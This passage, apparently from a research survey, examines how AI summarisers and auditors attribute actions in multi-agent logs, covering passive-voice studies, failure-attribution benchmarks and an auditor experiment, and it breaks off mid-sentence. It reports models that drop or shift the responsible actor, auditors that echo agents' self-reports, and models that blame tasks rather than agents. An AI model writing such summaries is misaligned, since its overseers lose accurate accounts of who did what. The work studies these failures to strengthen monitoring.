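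A model that avoids passives can still leave out the person or agent responsible. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected chats, essays and coding sessions from recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. All nine frontier and near-frontier models were more likely than people to give an inanimate subject to a verb that normally needs a living one. One of their examples is "`is_file()` swallows that and returns False". That is harmless in a bug report, because the function did cause the problem. But in an incident report, a model with the same habit might write "the cleanup script ate the orders table", naming the script instead of the agent that ran it. Clark and colleagues did not check how often such sentences leave out the actor, and they compared the coding sessions with posts on StackExchange, a question-and-answer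 site, rather than with reports of finished work.

Edited text can also lose references to people. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model contained 50% fewer pronouns and 14% more nouns than essays they wrote alone. Some of the missing pronouns were probably "I". Others may have been replaced by names, which would make the actor clearer.

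### Why counting passives is a poor test

Programs that count passives often use crude rules. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, counts a passive wherever a form of "be" is followed within two words by a word ending in "ed" or a listed irregular participle. This rule would count "the agent is indeed at fault" as a passive because "indeed" ends in "ed", and it would miss "the database got deleted" because that has no form of "be".

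Even an accurate count of passives without an actor would be hard to interpret, because most passives in ordinary English prose leave the actor out. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, applied a parser to about 2,000 news articles and found no actor in roughly 86% of the passives. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, ran a rule-based search on 366 titles and abstracts of research on generative AI in higher education and found no actor in 780 of 800 passives. Poudyal calls the counts imprecise and considers nominalisations the more important problem, since "governance is needed" leaves out who should govern. The texts are also published research, so the counts don't show how models summarise logs.

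### When models retell the news

Park and colleagues come closest to measuring whether models drop the actor. They had three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrite the articles. Each model wrote summaries about 55% as long as the article and stories of around 200 words from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or a neutral observer. Models from the other two families then compared each text with the article and looked for six kinds of distortion.

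Three of the six concern accountability. In "Vanishing Actor", the summary describes a harmful act but omits the person or group that the article named as responsible. "Role Reversal" swaps perpetrator and victim, and "Causal Fading" turns a stated cause into a mere sequence of events.

| | Original articles | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passives, as a share of predicates | 13.5% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
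| Agentless passives, as a share of predicates | 11.6% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Texts in which at least one judge found an accountability distortion | n/a | about 7% | about 34% |
| Texts in which both judges found one | n/a | 0.4% | 6.4% |

The stories had the fewest agentless passives but the most accountability distortions, so anyone who measured hidden actors by counting passives would have ranked the stories as the clearest of the three kinds of text. The judges found Vanishing Actor about six times as often in stories as in summaries. One article reports that a man allegedly raped his former partner, while the story says that the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". That sentence is active, but its subject is the conversation instead of the man.

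Ordinary fact checking also misses many of these cases, because a sentence that omits the actor doesn't contradict the source. Excluding topics such as trade and sports, where there is usually little blame to assign, 562 of the 1,445 stories did not contradict the article, but at least one judge found an accountability distortion in 34% of those 562. Of the distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67% made the perpetrator look less responsible. A model that summarised incidents with the same bias would tend to understate the responsibility of whoever caused them.

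The low figures for summaries are encouraging, and Role Reversal never occurred in them. But a summary that keeps half the text has plenty of room for names, and Anthropic's monitoring system compresses long interactions far more. The stories were shorter than the summaries (194 words on average against 304), so lack of space may explain part of their worse result, along with the instruction to write from a narrator's viewpoint. No one has separated these two causes. Asking for plain summaries of the same articles at several much shorter lengths could show when actors start to be left out.

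The gap between 0.4% and 7% also shows how much the result depends on the judge. Pairs of judges disagreed 66% of the time on accountability questions that involved a perpetrator, compared with 3% on other accountability questions. The three researchers then labelled 50 of the disputed cases themselves. They agreed moderately on whether a distortion had occurred but no better than chance on whether the narrator's viewpoint excused it. Disagreement about the narrator's viewpoint matters less for oversight, since an incident report has no narrator whose limited view could justify leaving out the culprit.

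### Wrong speakers in conversations

Summarising a conversation tests whether a model can keep several similar participants apart, which summarising a news article rarely does. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and trained annotators marked ten kinds of error. Earlier error lists for dialogue summaries, such as TofuEval's from 2024, had a category for confusing one person or thing with another but none specifically for swapped speakers.

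In the new list, "speaker misattribution" means that the summary credits one speaker's words to the other. Ramnath and colleagues report that most kinds of hallucination (statements that the conversation does not support) appeared in roughly 15 to 30% of summaries. About 24% of summaries had at least one hallucination about the speakers or the order of turns, so speaker misattribution occurred in at most about 24%. That maximum is high for conversations with two participants and only 4 to 20 turns, but the summariser was an open model from 2024, and a current one may do much better.

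Annotators found that 20.8% of summaries made another relevant error by presenting a speaker's claim as fact. For example, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it looked one up. Ramnath and colleagues note that this is acceptable when little is at stake. But if an agent falsely writes "I have backed up the database" in its log, the summary could report a backup that never happened. This would count as a fabrication, even though the summary names the right agent.

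Models were only moderately good at finding swapped speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 73%, GPT-5 71%, Llama 3.1 70B 70% and Qwen2.5 32B 59%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on summaries with the error and summaries without it, so guessing would score 50%. A second model like these would therefore be an unreliable check on whether a summary names the right agent.

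Meetings have more participants, so they should more closely resemble a run with several agents. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) includes a prompt for having a model list each phrase in a meeting summary that has the wrong speaker, along with the right one. The prompt would be a good basis for counting such errors, but the search found no count for summaries of real meetings.

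A meeting resembles an agent log in that participants take turns, refer back to earlier remarks and give one another tasks, and the summariser has to turn "I'll do it" into a statement about a named participant. The main difference is where the names come from. In a meeting, software has to identify speakers from the audio. It makes mistakes, though a summarising model can correct some of them, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025). A log usually takes its names from the software that ran the agents, so its labels should be more reliable unless agents share an account or a role.

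In other respects, agent logs are harder to summarize accurately than meetings. They are often much longer, and most of what matters in them is action rather than talk. Two copies of the same model also write alike, whereas people in a meeting have their own jobs and opinions that help show who said what. Someone who attended a meeting can also read the summary and object that they never agreed to something, but often no person watched the agents work.

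### How to score a summary of an agent log

Some recent systems check or constrain summaries of agent runs, but they don't measure how often the summaries get the actor wrong. *CompactionRL* (2026) uses a model to rate summaries from 0 to 5 for faithfulness and for how well they help an agent continue its task. *GenMem* (2026) gives its summariser nine fields to fill in and forbids it to invent tools, sources or evidence, but none of the fields is for the actor. Leaving out the actor is not a mistake if the run has only one agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a system that converts the log into a standard list of steps, which a model then explains. Such a list would be a useful starting point for scoring whether a summary names the right actor.

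The following procedure is a proposal rather than an established benchmark:

1. Before reading the summary, list the events in the log that matter. Write each as an actor, an action and an object, such as "cleanup agent, deleted, orders database". An instruction is a separate event, so "planning agent, told cleanup agent to delete, orders database" gets its own line. Leave out events whose actor the log does not identify, and check separately whether the summary guesses one.
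2. List the summary's claims in the same form. Use the whole summary to work out who "it" is, and leave the actor blank only if no sentence supplies one.
3. Match claims to events by action and object, ignoring the actor. Times or file names can distinguish repeated actions.
4. Compare the actors in each matched pair, then look at what remains unmatched on either side.

Suppose the log contains 40 events that matter, and comparison with the summary gives these invented results:

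| Symbol | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|
| K | The summary reports the event and keeps the right actor | 22 |
| E | It reports the event but names no actor | 6 |
| M | It names the wrong actor from the log | 3 |
| A | It names an actor who is not in the log | 1 |
| O | It omits the event entirely | 8 |
| I | It names an actor for an event that never happened | 2 |

The first five numbers add up to the 40 events in the log, which don't include the two invented events. The summary reports R = K + E + M + A = 32 real events and contains T = K + M + A + I = 28 claims that name an actor.

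| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | R / 40 | 32 / 40 = 80% |
| Actor kept | K / R | 22 / 32 = 69% |
| Erasure | E / R | 6 / 32 = 19% |
| Misattribution | M / R | 3 / 32 = 9% |
| Fabrication | (A + I) / T | 3 / 28 = 11% |
| Correct when it names someone | K / T | 22 / 28 = 79% |

Coverage measures omitted events separately from erasures because every summary has to omit something, and counting omissions as erasures would always make the shortest summaries look worst. But a model could improve its other scores by leaving out every event whose actor is hard to identify, so coverage should be reported alongside those scores.

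A single score would hide the choice between leaving an actor out and naming the wrong one. If the model removed the four wrong names from the 32 real events without replacing them, erasure would rise from 19% to 31% and misattribution would fall to zero. The share of names that are correct would rise from 79% to 92%, while the share of events with the right actor would stay at 69%. Most reviewers would probably prefer the revised summary, because they can see that a name is missing and open the log.

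Counting passives would give misleading results in the same example. If seven of the 32 reported events appear as agentless passives, and the previous sentence names the actor in five of those cases, the count would produce five false alarms and find two of the six erasures. It would miss the other four erasures, which might be worded as "a deletion occurred". It would also miss all the wrong names.

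One summary is not enough to judge a model. Three misattributions in the 32 events would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%, even if the events were independent. They are not, because a model that confuses two agents once may do so throughout. A test therefore needs many logs, and it should report serious events separately. Otherwise, thirty correctly attributed file reads could outweigh one deletion blamed on the wrong agent. Models could do the extraction and matching, but given their results on swapped speakers, people would need to check a good sample by hand.

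### The swap test

A summary can name the right actor for the wrong reason. In the invented log from the first section, a model might write that the cleanup agent deleted the database only because deleting things sounds like a cleanup agent's job. The summary would get a perfect score on that log, but the model would write the same thing if the planning agent had run the command.

An evaluator can detect this by swapping the two names everywhere in the log, including the actor fields, messages and file names, leaving everything else unchanged, and having the model summarise it again. The new summary should attribute the deletion to the planning agent and the instruction to the cleanup agent. If it still attributes the database deletion to the cleanup agent, the model relied on the name instead of the record.

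The score is the share of correctly attributed events whose actor changes as it should. Suppose 18 of the 22 correct attributions above switch to the other name, three keep the old one and one loses its actor. The score is then 18 / 22, or 82%. This assumes that all 22 events involve the two agents whose names changed. Events with other actors should stay the same, and a tester can check those too.

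Models don't write the same summary every time, so some of the four failures may be chance. The tester should also summarise the original log several times and count how often the names in the summaries change when none were swapped in the log. The tester can also repeat the test with neutral names such as "agent A" and "agent B". If the model makes mistakes with "planning" and "cleanup" but not with neutral names, the likely cause is that it assumes what each agent does from its name.

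A model can pass the swap test and still name the wrong agent. If it always names whichever agent spoke last before the deletion, the wrong name will change along with the log. A summary that says only "the orders database was deleted" names no agent, so it won't change and the test has nothing to check. The swap test therefore works only alongside the event-by-event score, which catches both errors.

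## Benchmarks: naming the responsible agent from a full log

No one seems to have scored summaries of agent logs event by event, but there is a lot of research on a related task called failure attribution. The task is to read the log of a failed run and name the agent and the step that caused the failure. Benchmarks for it are collections of logs from failed runs, labeled with the correct answers. The method being tested sees the full log, not the agents' own reports of what they did.

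### What counts as the responsible agent

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, write a log as an ordered list of steps, T = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each step has the form s = (c, a, x, z), where c is its position in the run, a is the actor, x is the text (messages, reasoning and tool calls) and z covers other details, such as the type of record. An attribution method is then a function

f(T, q) = (actor, step, type of error)

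where q is the task that the agents had to do. Many benchmarks leave out the type of error.

Most work takes its rule for the correct answer from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. The rule is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state it formally. Let Z be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Take a failed log, keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the agents continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The decisive step is the earliest of these,

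t* = min { t : Z(T with step t corrected) = 1 }

and the responsible agent is whichever agent acted at t*.

Suppose Dana's company adds a review agent, which has to read a database's description before approving its deletion. The cleanup agent deletes whatever the review agent approves. The run fails because the yearly audit needed the deleted "orders" database.

| Step | Actor | Action | Would correcting this step save the run? |
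|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | Proposes deleting "orders" because nobody has read it for 90 days | Yes |
| 2 | Review agent | Approves the proposal without opening the description | Yes |
| 3 | Cleanup agent | Deletes "orders" | Yes |
| 4 | Planning agent | Tells Dana that the cleanup is complete | No, the database is already gone |

Three of the steps are decisive errors. Step 1 is the earliest, so the responsible agent is the planning agent.

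*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. Under this rule the review agent is responsible rather than the planning agent, because the planning agent's bad proposal would have done no harm if the review agent had read the description.

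Both rules are reasonable, but neither identifies the cleanup agent, which deleted the database. A summary could therefore match a benchmark's label and still mislead people about who did what. For example, "The planning agent was responsible for deleting the orders database" agrees with the Who&When rule, but many readers would take it to mean that the planning agent ran the command.

### Who&When and its missing inputs

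Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to Jin and colleagues, 126 of the logs come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team. The questions require web searches, files and calculations. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log and explained their choices. In the original tests, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

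*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results for GPT-4o with random guessing. On the Captain-Agent logs, guessing finds the right step 19% of the time, but GPT-4o found it only 14% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It named the right agent 51% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. A model can name the right agent for the wrong reason, because an agent that made the decisive error usually appears in many other steps too.

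Part of the difficulty was that Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read, such as its instructions and the messages visible to it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures using such logs. If an agent uses a wrong date, for example, the log may not show whether it misread the right date or received the wrong one from another agent.

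Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs of Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a coding system with one agent, and the benchmark counts its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. The logs include each component's inputs, and the software can rerun the system from a chosen step. An AI agent that searched the logs for the error found the right step in 30% of runs with the full record, and in 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system. It named the right agent in 66% of runs with the full record and 54% without those fields.

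The paper's headline gain of "up to 76%" is the relative improvement from 17% to 30%, a difference of 13 percentage points, which is still large. Both versions of the log name the actor at every step, but one omits the information each agent had when it acted. A summariser that reads only agents' outputs would lack the same information.

### How the methods find an error

The simplest method is to give a model the whole log and ask which agent made the decisive error and at which step. Another is to show the model one step at a time, along with the earlier steps, and ask whether the error has occurred yet. A third is to ask which half of the log contains the error, then repeat the question on that half.

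It is unclear whether models do better when they read the whole log at once or go through it step by step. On Who&When, reading the whole log was better for finding the responsible agent, while going step by step was better for finding the decisive step. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues got better results for both by giving the model the whole log. They suspect that the step-by-step prompts became too long. Jin and colleagues found the opposite when they tested newer models on the Captain-Agent and Magentic-One parts of TraceElephant. GPT-5.6 Luna found 15% of the decisive steps on Captain-Agent and 8% on Magentic-One when it read whole logs, but 29% and 16% when it went step by step. The two studies prepared the logs differently, so the newer models may not be the reason for the different results.

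RecordRoute finds the decisive step before diagnosing what went wrong. This helps because the same error can appear in several steps, such as when one agent makes a false claim and another repeats it. RecordRoute represents each step by its words and word fragments, and learns from pairs of steps in the same log which one is more likely to be the decisive error. It then picks the highest-scoring step and copies the actor's name from that step's header. A separate classifier names the type of error from that step's text. On one benchmark, this gave the right actor, step and error type in 77% of logs, compared with 69% when the classifier read the full log.

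The system hides the headers while it ranks the steps, which stops it from blaming an agent because of the name in the header. Names inside the messages remain, so a swap test like the one described earlier would still be useful.

Other methods check their candidates before choosing an answer. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, or from a description of the failure if nobody complained. A model picks out earlier steps that may have contributed and labels each one, for example as the origin of the error, a step that passed it on, or a step where it became visible. The model can also propose that an agent failed to do something necessary. Fixed rules then correct some of the labels. If a step labelled as the origin seems to have inherited most of its error from earlier steps, the rules relabel it as one that passed the error on.

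SIRCA connects the steps in a graph and has a model propose repairs. It estimates whether a repair would work by removing the repaired steps from the graph and measuring how many of the paths to the complaint disappear. Because SIRCA doesn't rerun the agents, this estimate depends on the accuracy of the graph, which a model helped to build. Chen and colleagues' strongest method reruns the agents from the suspected step. This raised the rate of identifying the correct step from 30.3% to 33.3% but barely changed the rate for the correct agent (65.9% to 66.7%).

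ReCast runs the log through Qwen3.5-27B and collects the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing it. A small network trained on labelled logs ranks the steps using these numbers rather than a model's stated opinion.

### Results in late 2026

The table shows the share of logs in which each system found the right agent or step. A dash means the researchers did not report a score for agents.

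| Logs | System | Right agent | Right step | Random guess at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Captain-Agent | ReCast (Qwen3.5-27B) | – | 45.4% | 16 to 19% |
| Who&When, Captain-Agent | SIRCA (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | – | 44.4% | 16 to 19% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | ReCast (Qwen3.5-27B) | – | 33.3% | 4 to 6% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | SIRCA (five different models) | – | 22.4 to 31.0% | 4 to 6% |
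| TraceElephant, all systems | Rerunning suspected steps | 66.7% | 33.3% | 8.7% |
| TraceElephant, all systems | RecordRoute (word features) | – | 27.1% | 8.7% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | ReCast (Qwen3.5-27B) | – | 35.7% | 12.6% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | ReCast (Qwen3.5-27B) | – | 27.0% | 5.9% |
| AFTraj-2K | ReCast (Qwen3.5-27B) | – | 84.1% | 11.5% |
| Who&When Pro, text logs | RecordRoute (word features) | 85.1% | 88.5% | 31.1% |
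| Who&When Pro, text logs | ReCast (Qwen3.5-27B) | – | 91.4% | 25.7% |

These scores are not directly comparable. The text logs in Who&When Pro average about six steps, while the TraceElephant logs that Jin and colleagues used average 25, so a guess is much more likely to be right in the shorter logs. The method that reruns suspected steps also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, it found 60.6% of agents and 27.6% of steps.

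Even scores on the same logs can be hard to compare. ReCast's one-point lead over SIRCA on the Captain-Agent logs means little, because the two papers' scores for an older method, CHIEF, differ by about seven points. Jin and colleagues measured CHIEF at 39.8%. Jiang and colleagues report that SIRCA achieves a 36.59% relative improvement over CHIEF, which puts CHIEF at about 32.5%. Jin and colleagues left out two of the 126 logs, but that could change the score by only about a point.

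Results have nevertheless clearly improved since the original Who&When tests, at least for finding the step. Stronger models alone don't explain this. Jiang and colleagues ran SIRCA with five recent models and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its score. On the Captain-Agent logs, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 51.6% of steps correct, and Kimi K3 did worst, with 39.7%, but Kimi K3 did best on the Magentic-One logs.

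Several of the newest systems have a dash in the table instead of an agent score because their papers report only how often they found the right step. The log shows who took each step, so finding the right step also identifies the right agent. But a wrong step can still belong to the right agent, so the step score doesn't show how often a system would blame the wrong one. Liu and colleagues reported both scores for their own method on Who&When. It named the right agent in 46% of the Captain-Agent logs and 59% of the Magentic-One logs, and found the right step in 24% and 16%, respectively.

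Early errors may be especially hard to find. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, a method found 52% of decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% in the first third. An early planning mistake may look harmless until another agent acts on it. If models that write summaries have the same weakness, they will tend to name the agent that was working when the failure became visible and overlook the one that made the early mistake.

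### Why the highest scores may not carry over

Jin and colleagues made each of the 12,326 failed logs in *Who&When Pro* (2026) by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserting an error. They kept the log only if the run then failed. Unusually, nobody has to guess where the failure began, because the inserted error is known to have changed the outcome.

But deliberately inserted errors may look different from those that agents make on their own. Duan and colleagues masked the content words in these logs and withheld the tasks, and their system still found the right step 87% of the time. They present this as a sign that the system does not depend on the topic, but it could also mean that the inserted steps have a recognisable form. A system that learned to spot that form would do well on these logs and much worse on ordinary failures. The system did do much worse on TraceElephant,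 which contains ordinary failures, although TraceElephant's longer logs and smaller training set could also explain the drop.

The system also performed poorly on agent frameworks that it had not seen in training. In tests by Duan and colleagues, it found the right step in 49.0% of these logs, while always choosing the last step would have been right in 49.4%. It averaged 55% across frameworks, against 44% for StepFinder, an earlier system, but it probably won't score near 90% on agents that a company has built itself.

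High scores for naming the agent need a similar check. On Who&When Pro, always blaming the agent that acted first is correct 57% of the time. RecordRoute's 85% is well above this baseline, but a score of 60% would barely beat it.

### Testing the labels

A method's score also depends on whether the labels are right. The counterfactual definition requires someone to correct a step and run the agents again, but many labels come from people or models who read the log and judged what would have happened. Experts first labelled TraceElephant's logs independently. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. The final labels may well be better, but the initial disagreement shows that some failures have no obvious culprit.

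ReCast's training labels rely much more on models. For Who&When and TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues trained it on a new set of 1,496 failed runs. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the whole log and chose a step. In 1,112 cases (74%), the label came from agreement between the models. All valid answers matched in 766 of these cases, and two of the three models agreed in the other 346. People reviewed the remaining 384 runs. The published scores on Who&When and TraceElephant are still meaningful, since those benchmarks have their own labels. But the training labels weren't checked by replay, and three models can make the same mistake. For example, they might all choose the step where an error becomes obvious, which would train ReCast to do the same.

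ReCast's labels may also follow a slightly different rule from TraceElephant's. Jin and colleagues use the Who&When definition, under which the planning agent is responsible in the three-agent example, while TraceElephant would assign responsibility to the review agent. A system that learned one rule perfectly could therefore lose points when scored under the other.

*AgenTracer* (2026) describes replaying failed runs with corrected steps and inserting faults into successful runs to get labels closer to the counterfactual definition. Replay is a better test than opinion where possible. Replaying a real incident would be much harder, since nobody can rerun a past email exchange with the same people replying.

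### Who the labels leave out

ReCast defines the responsible agent as the one that acted at the decisive step, and only a model's action can be decisive. Jin and colleagues left out two Who&When logs that had no valid answer under this definition. Annotators had traced those failures to the output of a computer terminal, which is a tool rather than a model.

The same rule excludes people. Suppose the databases had no descriptions and Dana had forgotten to mention that some of them were needed for the audit. A better instruction from her would have saved the run, so by the counterfactual test her message would be as decisive an error as any the agents made, and an earlier one. But she is not a candidate, so the label goes to the first agent whose corrected action would have helped. The administrator who gave svc-ops its permissions can't receive the label either.

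This restriction makes sense for developers, who want to know which part of their system to fix, but less so for people who want to hold someone accountable. An oversight team that treated the benchmark's "responsible agent" as the responsible party would find an AI agent at fault every time, because only AI agents can be labeled responsible.

Models can also wrongly attribute an agent's failures to its circumstances. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) reports results on software tasks where the fault could lie with the agent or with the task itself, such as a broken test. People agreed almost perfectly on which was at fault (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). The best model, GPT-5.2 Codex with the ability to run code, came close at 0.83. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. A company that used such a model to sort its incidents would get too favourable a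 picture of its agents.

### Tracing an action to its source

In some newer benchmarks, the cause can be something other than an agent's step. The method starts from an action, whether or not anything went wrong, and must find what led to it.

Liu and colleagues' A³Bench contains 1,396 questions about agents' actions. In one example, a customer service agent cancels a flight reservation. The answer to why it was allowed to cancel is in the company's policy, and the reservation number came from the customer's message. Other questions ask how a failure spread or what led to unsafe behaviour. Two reviewers checked the labels and agreed on 97.2% of the cases that both had seen.

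The researchers' system combines rankings from three small models, and another model chooses between the top candidates when they disagree. It found the labelled source for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models they tested. When the researchers changed only the question and kept the log and the action the same, the ranking changed, so the system was responding to the question rather than always picking the most prominent step. Someone writing a summary has no such question and has to decide whether the reader needs the policy, the instruction or the agent.

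*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts more kinds of things as causes. In its 1,351 logs, the main cause of an action may be a user's instruction, a stored memory, a tool's output or a configuration setting. In one example, an instruction saved in an agent's memory later leads the agent to disclose banking records. Models wrote and reviewed many of the labels, with some human checking, so the worry about ReCast's labels applies here too.

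Even this wider list leaves out some of the people involved. The benchmark could trace a deletion to a configuration setting, but not to the administrator who chose it, unless the log also recorded who that was. Liu and colleagues write that their traces do not assign responsibility to individuals and should support, not replace, human judgement in important audits.

### Finding the actor and mentioning it

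A high score on these benchmarks would show that a method can find the responsible agent when asked, but not that a model will mention the agent when asked only for a summary. The same model might correctly answer "the planning agent" to a direct question, then write "the orders database was deleted during a storage cleanup" in a summary. ReCast and RecordRoute don't write summaries, so their scores don't measure wording.

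A low score doesn't prove that a model writes bad summaries, either. Deciding which of three errors was decisive is hard, but the log in the example clearly records which agent proposed the deletion, which approved it and which carried it out. A summary that reported all three without choosing one would fail the benchmark, which requires a single answer, but an overseer would learn more from it than from the correct answer.

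The benchmarks could still help measure erasure. A researcher could ask a model for an ordinary summary of each log, then ask in a separate session which agent caused the failure, so that the question doesn't remind the model to name someone in the summary. Suppose the model names the right agent in 66 of 100 logs when asked, but only 45 of its summaries of those 66 logs connect that agent with the decisive action. In the other 21, the model could identify the agent but left the connection out of its summary. Better reasoning would probably not fix those omissions, but an instruction to name the agent might.

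Logs of failed runs can't be used to measure how often a model blames an agent when nothing went wrong. Every log in Who&When and TraceElephant has a responsible agent, so a method loses no points for always naming one. AFTraj-2K includes successful runs, but Jin and colleagues tested ReCast only on the failed ones. Monitors in real use mostly read logs of runs without serious incidents, so a model that had learned to blame an agent in every log could produce many false accusations.

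## Experiments with auditors who read reports instead of logs

Benchmarks such as Who&When give the method being tested a log to read. But when the agents belong to different companies, there may be no shared log, and an investigator may receive only reports in which each agent describes its own step. Suppose Dana's company buys backups from another firm, and that firm's agent files this report: "Problem found. Type: missing data. Suspected origin: cleanup agent. Details: the orders database is absent from tonight's copy." The suspected origin is the report's conclusion field, and it holds a guess, while the other fields hold observations.

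Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, found that an auditor model, which has to decide where the fault began, mostly repeats the guess instead of checking it against the other evidence. This problem is different from missing evidence. Chen and colleagues had shown that models find the responsible agent less often when part of the log is missing, but Arslan's central experiment kept the observations the same and removed only the guess.

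### A supply chain with planted defects

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six links: raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution intake and retail intake. One agent handles each link and files a report when it finishes. In half the runs, a defect enters at one of the first five links, so that a later agent could detect it. Some defects are inconsistencies, such as a quantity that contradicts figures already in the paperwork, and others are omissions of a required record. Arslan dropped a third kind before the experiment because both models detected it every time.

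The 480 basic cases include 96 defects at each of the five links, so an auditor that always accused the same link would be right 20% of the time. Each case also has a version with no defect, which shows how often the agents raise false alarms. Arslan ran both versions five times under each of 12 sets of instructions, which makes 57,600 runs per model. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini in one set of runs (the GPT chain) and on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other (the Claude chain). The main auditor was a third model, Qwen3-30B.

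The agents never read one another's reports. After each step, the software adds a fixed completion marker to the paperwork, and at the link where the defect enters, it also adds the defect's text. One agent's suspicion therefore can't influence the next agent, and it can reach the auditor only through a filed report. This makes the results easier to interpret but the setting less realistic. In a real pipeline, later agents might copy an early suspicion, and the auditor could mistake the copies for independent agreement.

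One person checked a sample of 40 cases without seeing the answers. All the labels were correct and there were no accidental defects, but only 70% of the cases passed as unambiguous, against a target of 90%. In a follow-up on 20 defective cases, the facts were clear in all 20, but whether the defect mattered was arguable in 10, all of them omissions. So an agent that does not mention a missing certificate is not always making an obvious mistake.

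The choice of models also limits the results. Arslan tried seven other inexpensive models as chain agents, and five of them raised an alarm at fewer than 5% of the links they handled in defective runs. Three raised none in 300 attempts. An auditor relying on reports from those agents would have had almost no information about the defects.

### The hypothesis that failed

Arslan began with a different question, preregistering the hypothesis that agents would raise fewer alarms when they shared responsibility for raising them, and that the effect would grow as more companies took part. One, three or six companies ran the six links. Some agents read that they were personally responsible for flagging anomalies, and others read that all participants shared the duty. Control groups read similar individual or collective wording about documentation.

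The data did not support the hypothesis. The estimated growth of the effect was 1.1 percentage points on the GPT chain (95% confidence interval −3.1 to 5.2) and −1.3 points on the Claude chain (−4.1 to 1.5). Arslan calls this result null and reports it first.

Individual responsibility did seem to help a little, regardless of the number of companies. It widened the gap between the alarm rates on defective and clean runs by 3.8 points on the GPT chain and 5.9 on the Claude chain. Arslan had not planned this analysis, and on the GPT chain almost all of the effect came from the most emphatic of three wordings.

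### Filed reports compared with the paperwork

The auditor had to name the link where the defect entered, once from the agents' filed reports and once from the raw documentation of the same runs.

| Chain | Auditor reads | Right link | Mutual information | Answer matches an agent's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Filed reports | 26.0% | 0.065 bits | 95.0% |
| GPT | Raw documentation | 63.9% | 1.073 bits | 47.6% |
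| Claude | Filed reports | 63.2% | 0.809 bits | 95.0% |
| Claude | Raw documentation | 63.3% | 1.057 bits | 65.3% |

On the GPT chain, reading reports instead of documentation cut the auditor's accuracy from 63.9% to 26.0%, only slightly better than accusing the same link every time. On the Claude chain, it made no difference to accuracy. In both chains, 95% of the auditor's choices were links that some agent had suggested, so its accuracy depended on how good the suggestions were.

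To examine this, Arslan separated the runs in which at least one agent had suggested the true link from those in which none had.

| Chain | Had any agent suggested the true link? | Runs | Right link, from reports | Right link, from documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | No | 5,875 | 4.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT | Yes | 4,003 | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Claude | No | 2,414 | 8.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude | Yes | 6,468 | 80.6% | 69.1% |

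When no GPT agent had suggested the true link, the auditor found it in 4.1% of runs. Guessing at random among the five links would have been right 20% of the time, and always accusing link 5, the most common origin in that group, would have been right 31% of the time. The comparison with guessing makes the auditor's reasoning look worse than it is, because all the suggestions in this group were wrong and an auditor that always repeated one would score zero. The 4.1% therefore measures how rarely the auditor departed from the suggestions. The 60.3% is more informative because it shows that the same model could often find the origin of the same defects when it read the paperwork.

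The last row of the table shows that the auditor did better with the reports than with the documentation when a Claude agent had suggested the true link.

The comparison between reports and documentation can't show what caused the auditor's errors, because the two differ in many ways. It also departs from the preregistered plan, which had the auditor reading only the messages passed between links. The system has no such messages, so Arslan gave the auditor the filed reports, including the suspected origins. Arslan acknowledges that this change may have contributed to the gap, since the suspected origins turned out to cause many of the errors.

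### What the auditor's answer reveals

Accuracy doesn't distinguish an auditor that is often wrong but responds to the evidence from one that gives the same answer every time. Mutual information does. It measures how much the auditor's answer reduces uncertainty about the true link. If x is the true link and y is the link the auditor names, then

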